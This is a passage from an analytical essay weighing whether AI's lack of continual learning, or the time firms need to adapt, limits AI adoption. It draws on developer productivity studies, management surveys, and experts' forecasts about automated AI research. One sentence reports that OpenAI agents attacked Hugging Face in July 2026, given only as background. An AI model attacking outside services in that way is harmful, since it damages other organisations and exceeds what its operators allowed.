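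The comparison also makes immigration look easier than it is. Byrnes chose unusually capable immigrants for the comparison, and they apply for jobs that employers have already designed for people. Even so, a foreign surgeon who arrives with all the necessary skills may wait years for a licence to practise.

In their February 2026 interview, Amodei told Patel that adoption delays are real and not only due to the models' limits. His example was Claude Code, which any programmer can install easily. Start-ups and keen individuals adopt it many months before a large food company does. At the food company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers then have to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

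This is fairly strong evidence, because both kinds of customer can buy the same product. But a model that cannot learn a customer's unusual software and unwritten rules may help a large, old company less than a start-up, because the older company probably has more of both.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think firms take time to reorganise and to approve and integrate AI. They expect this to take decades, while Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology.

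Amodei guessed that AI might reach the level of his "country of geniuses" within one or two years, but that it could take another year or two, or even five, to bring in trillions of dollars. He has a financial reason to take that delay seriously, because Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for revenue of $1 trillion a year and earned only $800 billion. He therefore buys less computing power than his hopes for the technology would justify. The same caution would make sense if he doubted the models, so it does not settle the dispute.

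The two explanations do lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If the models lack abilities | If firms need time |
|---|---|---|
| Firms keep using the same model for two years | Use levels off once they have found the tasks it can do | Use keeps growing as more firms approve it and reorganise |
| A much better model comes out | Use rises quickly, even in firms that have not reorganised | Use rises slowly, and mostly in firms that have |
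| A new firm starts without old procedures | It automates little more than other firms | It automates much more |
| A model begins to learn on the job | Use rises quickly if learning was the missing ability | Use changes little at first |

The first test would be the clearest, but nobody can run it because developers replace their models every few months. Both explanations can also be partly right.

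### Comparing AI revenue with wages

Patel also argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI as capable as knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions. He puts the AI companies' revenue roughly 10,000 times lower, and says this is because the models are nowhere near as capable.

If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion a year, the lowest reading of "tens of trillions", a factor of 10,000 implies revenue of $2 billion. The $50 trillion that Patel later gave for wages in general implies $5 billion. But Amodei told Patel that Anthropic alone started 2026 with annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of about $10 billion. Patel's figure for the whole industry is therefore too low by a factor of at least five using the first wage figure, or at least two using the second.

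| Annual revenue | Wages of $20 trillion are larger by | Wages of $50 trillion are larger by |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (Anthropic, start of 2026) | 2,000 times, or 3.3 orders of magnitude | 5,000 times, or 3.7 orders |
| $100 billion | 200 times, or 2.3 orders | 500 times, or 2.7 orders |
| $1 trillion | 20 times, or 1.3 orders | 50 times, or 1.7 orders |

The last two rows are the revenue Anthropic would reach at the end of 2026 and 2027 if it kept growing tenfold a year. Amodei used these figures to illustrate the problem of buying computing power, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat. Each tenfold increase removes one order of magnitude from the gap, so an argument based on its size can become outdated within a year or two.

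The gap is also hard to interpret, because AI can cost less than the work it replaces. Suppose an AI replaces workers who earn $100,000 a year, and competition between AI companies pushes its price down to $5,000 a year per worker replaced. If it took over a tenth of all knowledge work, or $2 trillion in wages, the AI companies would earn $100 billion. They would earn the same if 200 million workers each paid $500 a year for an assistant and nobody lost a job. So we can't infer from revenue alone how much work AI has automated.

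Anthropic's revenue went from about $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, while it sold models whose weights did not change with everyday use. AI companies evidently don't need that kind of continual learning to grow sales very quickly, which supports Amodei's view that existing methods can earn a lot of money.

Company adoption and revenue don't prove that the models can do whole jobs. Customers may be buying help with separate tasks, and programming is a large part of what Anthropic sells. Frequent new releases also partly substitute for learning on the job, since each one corrects weaknesses of the last. Nobody knows how much more revenue a model that learned on the job would have brought in.

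Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, so high revenue is compatible with his view of jobs. But he expected that revenue to come with significant progress on continual learning. If the revenue came well before such progress, he would have underestimated how much models can generate without it.

### One company's attempt to double its output

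Studies of programmers show in more detail how AI changes work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit their use of AI tools, so the researchers regard the results as an upper bound for the industry. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

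Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant. The researchers think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

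The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The effect grew over time, which is the most interesting result for continual learning. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer began to use AI, but month-by-month estimates put it at 1.51 times the earlier level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. Using the models did not update their weights, so if experience caused the growth, most of it probably came from people learning what to delegate and how to explain it, perhaps helped by instructions they wrote for the AI.

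But three new Claude models came out during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new models from the effect of experience. Productive developers also accumulate more AI use, which would make experience look more valuable than it is. If the human explanation is right, lasting learning is valuable, as Patel says, but people can do that learning while the model stays the same. The developer then becomes more productive and stays in her job, because she has learned how to work with the AI.

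The gain also varied with the age of the code. Using AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of project files) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Patel and Byrnes would expect this difference if old code depends on many decisions that nobody wrote down. It counts somewhat against Amodei's claim that a model can learn what it needs by reading the code. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the reason for the difference.

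Reviewing soon became a problem. The company's developers together produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The company responded mostly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
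| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure would not detect code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, but they went through no more rounds of revision than others and were merged just as often. If the AI kept breaking the company's unwritten rules, we would expect reviewers to send its work back more often. A shortage of reviewers therefore explains the delay better than the AI's ignorance of those rules. Developers may still have corrected such mistakes before submitting the work, which the reviews would not show.

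Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 70%. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, not counting the cost of reviewers' time.

### From written code to software that people use

Pull requests earn a company money only if they lead to something a customer wants. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work beyond the pull request, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

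The study covered tools that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all of these increased their output as follows:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
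| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits thus led to only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the work people do at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value of zero would mean that a project always needs them in a fixed proportion.

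An example with invented weights shows how strict a limit this is. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted work and H the human work at the next stage. If both start at 1 and count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives the output as

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With H unchanged, raising A to 2.8 increases output by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would increase it by only 26%. At that point, the firm can gain much more by speeding up the human stage than by producing more code.

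These results show that people's work limits the output, but not why people still have to do that work. They may review code because the AI makes careless mistakes, because it doesn't know what the project needs, or because the firm requires a person's approval. An AI that learned on the job would help most in the second case. Patel could accept the study's numbers and still think that AI's inability to learn on the job causes many of the human bottlenecks.

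The size of the gains also followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that much of the improvement came from what AI developers had put into the models before release. Amodei's estimate shows the same difference between writing code and overall progress. He told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, but in February 2026 he put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

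New software may face a further limit after release. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. Releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025 on all but SourceForge, where little changed. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

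The new apps may be worse, or users may need time to discover them, and the data fit both explanations. A model that learned from users' reactions might improve the apps if they are worse. But if users have no more time or interest to spare, better learning would help one app win users from another without raising total use.

The study covers public projects and apps but leaves out most software companies write for themselves, so its figure for releases may be too low or too high for a firm like the one He and colleagues studied. Programming is also the most advanced use of AI, so the numbers are weak evidence of how large the gains are in other office work.

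### What managers report

Most of the evidence on the wider economy comes from surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, which the consulting firm McKinsey carried out in May and June. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

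This is a little surprising if approvals and old procedures are the main obstacle, since large organisations usually have more of both. But they also have more money and technical staff, which may matter more. Amodei's start-ups are unusual among small firms, most of which do not employ people who follow every new AI product.

In the survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39% in the previous year's survey by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025).

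The benefits could have grown even though the share stayed flat. A firm whose profit rose by 1% because of AI in one year and by 4% in the next would answer yes both times. The share reporting a significant effect of at least 5% also stayed the same, at about 6%, which is stronger evidence that the benefits stopped growing. But few respondents can know what their firm's profit would have been without AI. Competition can also turn higher productivity into lower prices for customers and leave profits unchanged.

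How a company organises its work seems to affect how much it gains from AI. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% of companies had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Similarly, research shows that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only when firms also changed their procedures and trained their staff. *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) cites the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

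However, the survey doesn't show whether redesign led to success. Firms may be more willing to reorganise once AI has proved useful, and the successful group had only 92 respondents. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising companies, so it has an interest in finding that redesign helps.

Managers have been poor at predicting AI's effect on jobs. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. About two-thirds reported little or no change. These are percentages of organisations, not of jobs, so they don't test Patel's estimate that less than 25% of white-collar employment would be lost if AI progress stopped.

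### Why firms hold back

In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, one respondent in five said the cost of running AI had limited its use. The most successful firms were about three times as likely as others to report this for coding agents, probably because they had found more work for the agents to do. Cost can therefore become the main limit on AI use where AI is already useful.

The published results contain no comparable figure for AI that loses context or fails to improve with experience, so they can't show whether firms regard this as a bigger problem than cost. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the report's contributors, writes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". This is a consultant's judgement, and respondents did not choose it from a list of reasons.

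Amodei's impression of what Claude Code's users complain about is more specific, but it probably leaves out people who gave up on the tool early. He does name poor computer use as one obstacle to adoption.

Even answers to a direct survey question about learning would be hard to interpret. A manager who says that an AI system "doesn't understand our business" may mean that the system didn't retain last month's corrections. But the manager could make the same complaint if the firm never gave the system the right documents, or if the system drew the wrong conclusion from them. Only the first problem is clearly a failure to learn from experience.

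A firm could test whether a lack of continual learning limits its use of AI by giving half of its teams an assistant that keeps notes and corrections from one assignment to the next, and the other half the same assistant without them. If the first group needed fewer corrections after six months and handed over more of its work, the lack of learning had been a real limit. If its assistants improved but their work still waited for the same approvals, the firm's procedures would be the more urgent problem. The firm would need a third group, whose assistant was also trained on the corrections, to find out whether updating the model's weights adds anything.

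## Forecasts, and whether automated AI research would solve the problem first

A six-month trial like this could be out of date before it ended, because AI companies release new models every few months. If one of those models could learn a job as a person does, the firm would no longer care much about the results. Predictions of when someone will solve continual learning range from 2026 to the 2040s.

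### What people have predicted

The dates differ partly because the forecasters have different achievements in mind. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, which could mean far less than Patel's example.

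| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would count as success | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | Even odds by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same, in reply to Patel | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee or intern | In about a decade |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | In 5 to 20 years |
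| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 years after a first version |
| Douglas | Reported in January 2026 | A "satisfying" solution | 2026 |

Patel's argument for 2032 was that seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 was still new seven years earlier. He also expects the chance of a breakthrough in any one year to fall after 2030, because he thinks shortages of chips, electricity and money will end the growth in computing power used to train leading models. That computing power had been growing more than fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold in five years. If researchers haven't solved the problem by the time this growth ends, he thinks it could take until the 2040s.

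In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy* that useful agents were about a decade away. Continual learning was only one of the things he found missing, along with general intelligence, computer use and the ability to handle more than text. He said the estimate was an intuition based on 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out. He also suspected that people transfer the day's experience into the brain's "weights" during sleep, and said that language models have no equivalent.

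Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees the ability to learn as the goal itself. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that a superintelligence might start like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He thinks today's methods will keep improving for a while and then "peter out", because models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100 hours.

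Sutskever thinks the problem is solvable because people learn mathematics and programming well, although both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people use some general principle of learning that a machine could also use. He said he had opinions about what that principle was but could not discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge whether 5 years is more realistic than 20.

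### Whether continual learning was solved in 2026

By the end of November 2026, AI products had made some progress towards what Douglas predicted. *Prosaic Continual Learning* had forecast, more modestly, that notes and memory would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and the newest models do gain from their own notes in Epoch AI's board game. But memory in everyday products was still clumsy. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, complains that Claude's memory would connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. It describes continual learning as "entirely explicit", meaning text files that software loads at the right moment.

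Some companies can now regularly retrain a model on their own work. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, connects an open model to a customer's applications, collects feedback on the model's work and retrains it automatically. Its customers include Harvey, which trains models on the details of analysing contracts. This is continual learning in the weights if the models keep their earlier abilities and the customer has enough feedback to train on.

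Google researchers presented a more ambitious method in October 2026, but it is still research. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes how it gives a model a "sleep" phase. While the model is in use, it holds new information in fast, temporary memory. During sleep it takes no input, and training copies this information into previously unused weights, so that it doesn't overwrite old knowledge. The model then generates practice examples that mix different subjects and trains on the best of them. In one test, a model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another and forgot almost nothing. According to *Transformer*, Ali Behrouz, one of the researchers, told an investor that their earlier method, Nested Learning, might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that".

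| What "solved" could mean | Evidence from 2026 | Was Douglas right? |
|---|---|---|
| Products keep useful notes between sessions | Newer models use notes better, but still bring up irrelevant ones | Partly |
| A company can keep retraining its own model | Trajectory sells this for open models | Yes, for some customers |
| A general assistant learns from everyday use in its weights | Google has published a method | Probably not |
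| AI learns a job as well as a person | In November, none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Almost certainly not |

A "satisfying" solution should at least mean that ordinary users no longer notice the problem, and by that standard the prediction was wrong. Patel's prediction of an incomplete first version fits the evidence better, though he was thinking of large AI companies, not start-ups.

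Douglas's forecast for computer use was probably too early as well. In 2025 he and his colleague Trenton Bricken told Patel they expected agents to be able to reliably do a user's taxes by the end of 2026. In June 2026 the best agent completed only a fifth of the office tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

### The argument that the bottleneck is temporary

Kokotajlo expects continual learning sooner than Patel does, mainly because he expects AI to speed up the research. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he noted that they hardly disagreed about when AI could do a small business's taxes. He expected AI to surpass the best programmers at about the same time, in early 2028. Better programming would then speed up AI research until AI could do all of it, so an advance that seems likely to come in 2032 would instead arrive later in 2028.

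His scenario *AI 2027* describes how this might look. Developers first retrain their models on new data every week, then every day, and increasingly use records of the models' own work. A better method that AI has helped to discover later replaces these clumsy updates. By December 2025 Kokotajlo still expected something like this, but thought it would take longer than in the scenario.

If he is right, the lack of continual learning could be the main obstacle to automating jobs today and still disappear within a few years. An AI can write code for experiments on learning without knowing how an accounts office records train fares.

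Patel finds it very implausible that automated AI research would solve continual learning first. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he compares the idea to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. People have looked for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he doubts that automated researchers could find it without even "the basic learning capabilities that children have".

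An inventor doesn't always need the ability that the invention has. Programmers who play chess badly have written programs that beat every human player. Patel's objection is more convincing if research requires continual learning. A good researcher spends months finding out which ideas fail and why. If an AI can't do that without continual learning, automated research can't be the way to get continual learning.

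Kokotajlo replied below the essay that AI only has to speed up ordinary research. In his example, continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. A future version of Claude might write nearly all the code, analyse the results well and suggest follow-up experiments. After a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take only 1 to 3. This is a good answer to Patel, because people can still supply the judgement that comes from long experience. But relying on them means that research can go only as fast as they can work.

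Greenblatt's view that AI will automate AI research before it matches human sample efficiency is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo's reply requires. It relies on models practising before release, which suits AI research better than most work because a model can run many small experiments and measure the results. Judging which small results will still hold in a very large model is harder to practise, because each test is expensive.

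Sutskever's account of past breakthroughs offers some support for both sides. He told Patel that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, needed only two graphics chips. The transformer's developers used at most 64 chips for any one experiment. If the next breakthrough takes as little computing power to test, automated researchers could try many candidates. But Sutskever also said that AI now has more companies than ideas. If good ideas are scarce, faster programming will help less than Kokotajlo expects.

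### How much faster research would have to become

Kokotajlo's figures imply that research becomes about five times as fast, because 5 years shrink to 1 and 15 shrink to 3. If AI instantly does a share *s* of the researchers' work and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is

1/(1 − *s*)

AI would have to do 80% of the work to make research five times as fast. Doing half of it would only double the speed. The speedup would be larger if AI also tried many experiments that people would never have had time for, and smaller if people had to check the AI's work or if experiments had to wait for computing power.

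The next table assumes that research runs at 1.2 times its normal speed in 2026 and 2027, in line with Amodei's estimate of a 15–20% speed-up from coding models. From the start of 2028, research runs at the speed shown in the table. Each row uses a different guess about how many years from the start of 2026 continual learning would have taken without AI's help.

| Years needed without AI's help | Stays at 1.2 times | Rises to 2 times | Rises to 5 times |
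|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2030 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 10 | 2034 | 2031 | 2029 |
| 20 | 2042 | 2036 | 2031 |

Kokotajlo's date of 2028 requires both a fivefold speed-up in research and a problem at the easy end of Sutskever's range. But doubling the speed of research would solve a ten-year problem three years sooner than a 1.2-fold speed-up would. Automated research could therefore matter a great deal without causing the sudden acceleration in *AI 2027*.

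Karpathy gave Patel another reason to doubt that better algorithms alone would be enough. He once rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits and halved its errors by using algorithms from the following 33 years. To reduce them further, he needed ten times as much training data and more computation. AI could discover better algorithms quickly and still have to wait for data or chips.

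### How much AI research is already automated

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the 26% meant that AI now saves researchers 26% of their time, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35. The share's rapid growth is more impressive than its level, but an outside assessment would make both more convincing.

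The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Its intern is the kind of help Kokotajlo has in mind, but it doesn't yet show the independent judgement that Patel doubts. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found a similar gap. Agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but the original researchers rejected the results.

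AI systems can also edit other models' weights directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that GPT-6 Astra repaired a fault in a small language model this way, without any training. The repair raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who did not take part, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. That would be consistent with Kokotajlo's argument, which depends on AI speeding up familiar kinds of research, but the repair is not evidence that AI can find a new principle of learning.

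In a preprint from November, an open model with 27 billion parameters edited some of its own weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Continual learning would require such improvements to build on each other, but these did not, because each session started from the original weights. Nobody had replicated the result by late November.

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) found that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. For example, if better AI sped up research by 20 percentage points, the resulting progress added another 10, and the next round added 5, the total speed-up would level off at 40%. The finding is evidence against a runaway acceleration in 2026, but weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's claim about continual learning. A 40% speed-up would still shorten ten years of research to about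 seven, and the loop may become stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Most of these forecasters know a lot about AI, but even an expert's reasons can quickly become outdated, as Karpathy's did. In October 2025 he told Patel that coding agents had been little help with nanochat, his 8,000-line program for building a chatbot. They kept trying to add a standard component that he had deliberately replaced. He concluded that they were bad at writing code nobody had written before, which is what AI research needs, and gave this as one reason his timelines were longer than other people's.

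A few months later, Karpathy had changed his mind about agents. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that an agent built him a working video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes. A dashboard is fairly ordinary software, so this doesn't fully answer his earlier point about new ideas. He also said that agents still needed human judgement and taste. *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026) explains that he joined Anthropic in May 2026 to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. By autumn, he was more worried that people could not keep up with AI's output. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view that AI can now do years of highly technical work in weeks, but that thousands of agents together produce more than people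 can properly review.

Many forecasters also have money or a reputation at stake. Anthropic benefits if customers and investors believe its models will soon learn on the job. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion to try a different approach, so it benefits if people believe current methods will stall. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, whose own company works on continual learning, says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his algorithm. These interests favor different conclusions and don't make anyone wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to published results than to a forecaster's confidence, especially when the forecaster cannot reveal the evidence.

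*Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In October he wrote in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", and openly described himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it. His forecast leaves open when AI will learn on the job, because an AI could build a better successor whose weights are still fixed after release.

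The forecasts are also not independent. Patel interviewed Douglas, Karpathy and Sutskever, and Kokotajlo and Greenblatt were replying to his essays. Because all five discussed the same argument with Patel, their forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of separate studies would.

Kokotajlo's forecast is more useful than most because it includes intermediate steps. If AI can do nearly all programming by early 2028, research should speed up sharply and continual learning should follow within about a year. If AI reaches that level on time but still learns poorly on the job in 2030, his main reason for disagreeing with Patel will have been wrong. If AI still can't do nearly all programming by 2030, the lack of continual learning will be only weak evidence about whether automated research could have solved the problem.
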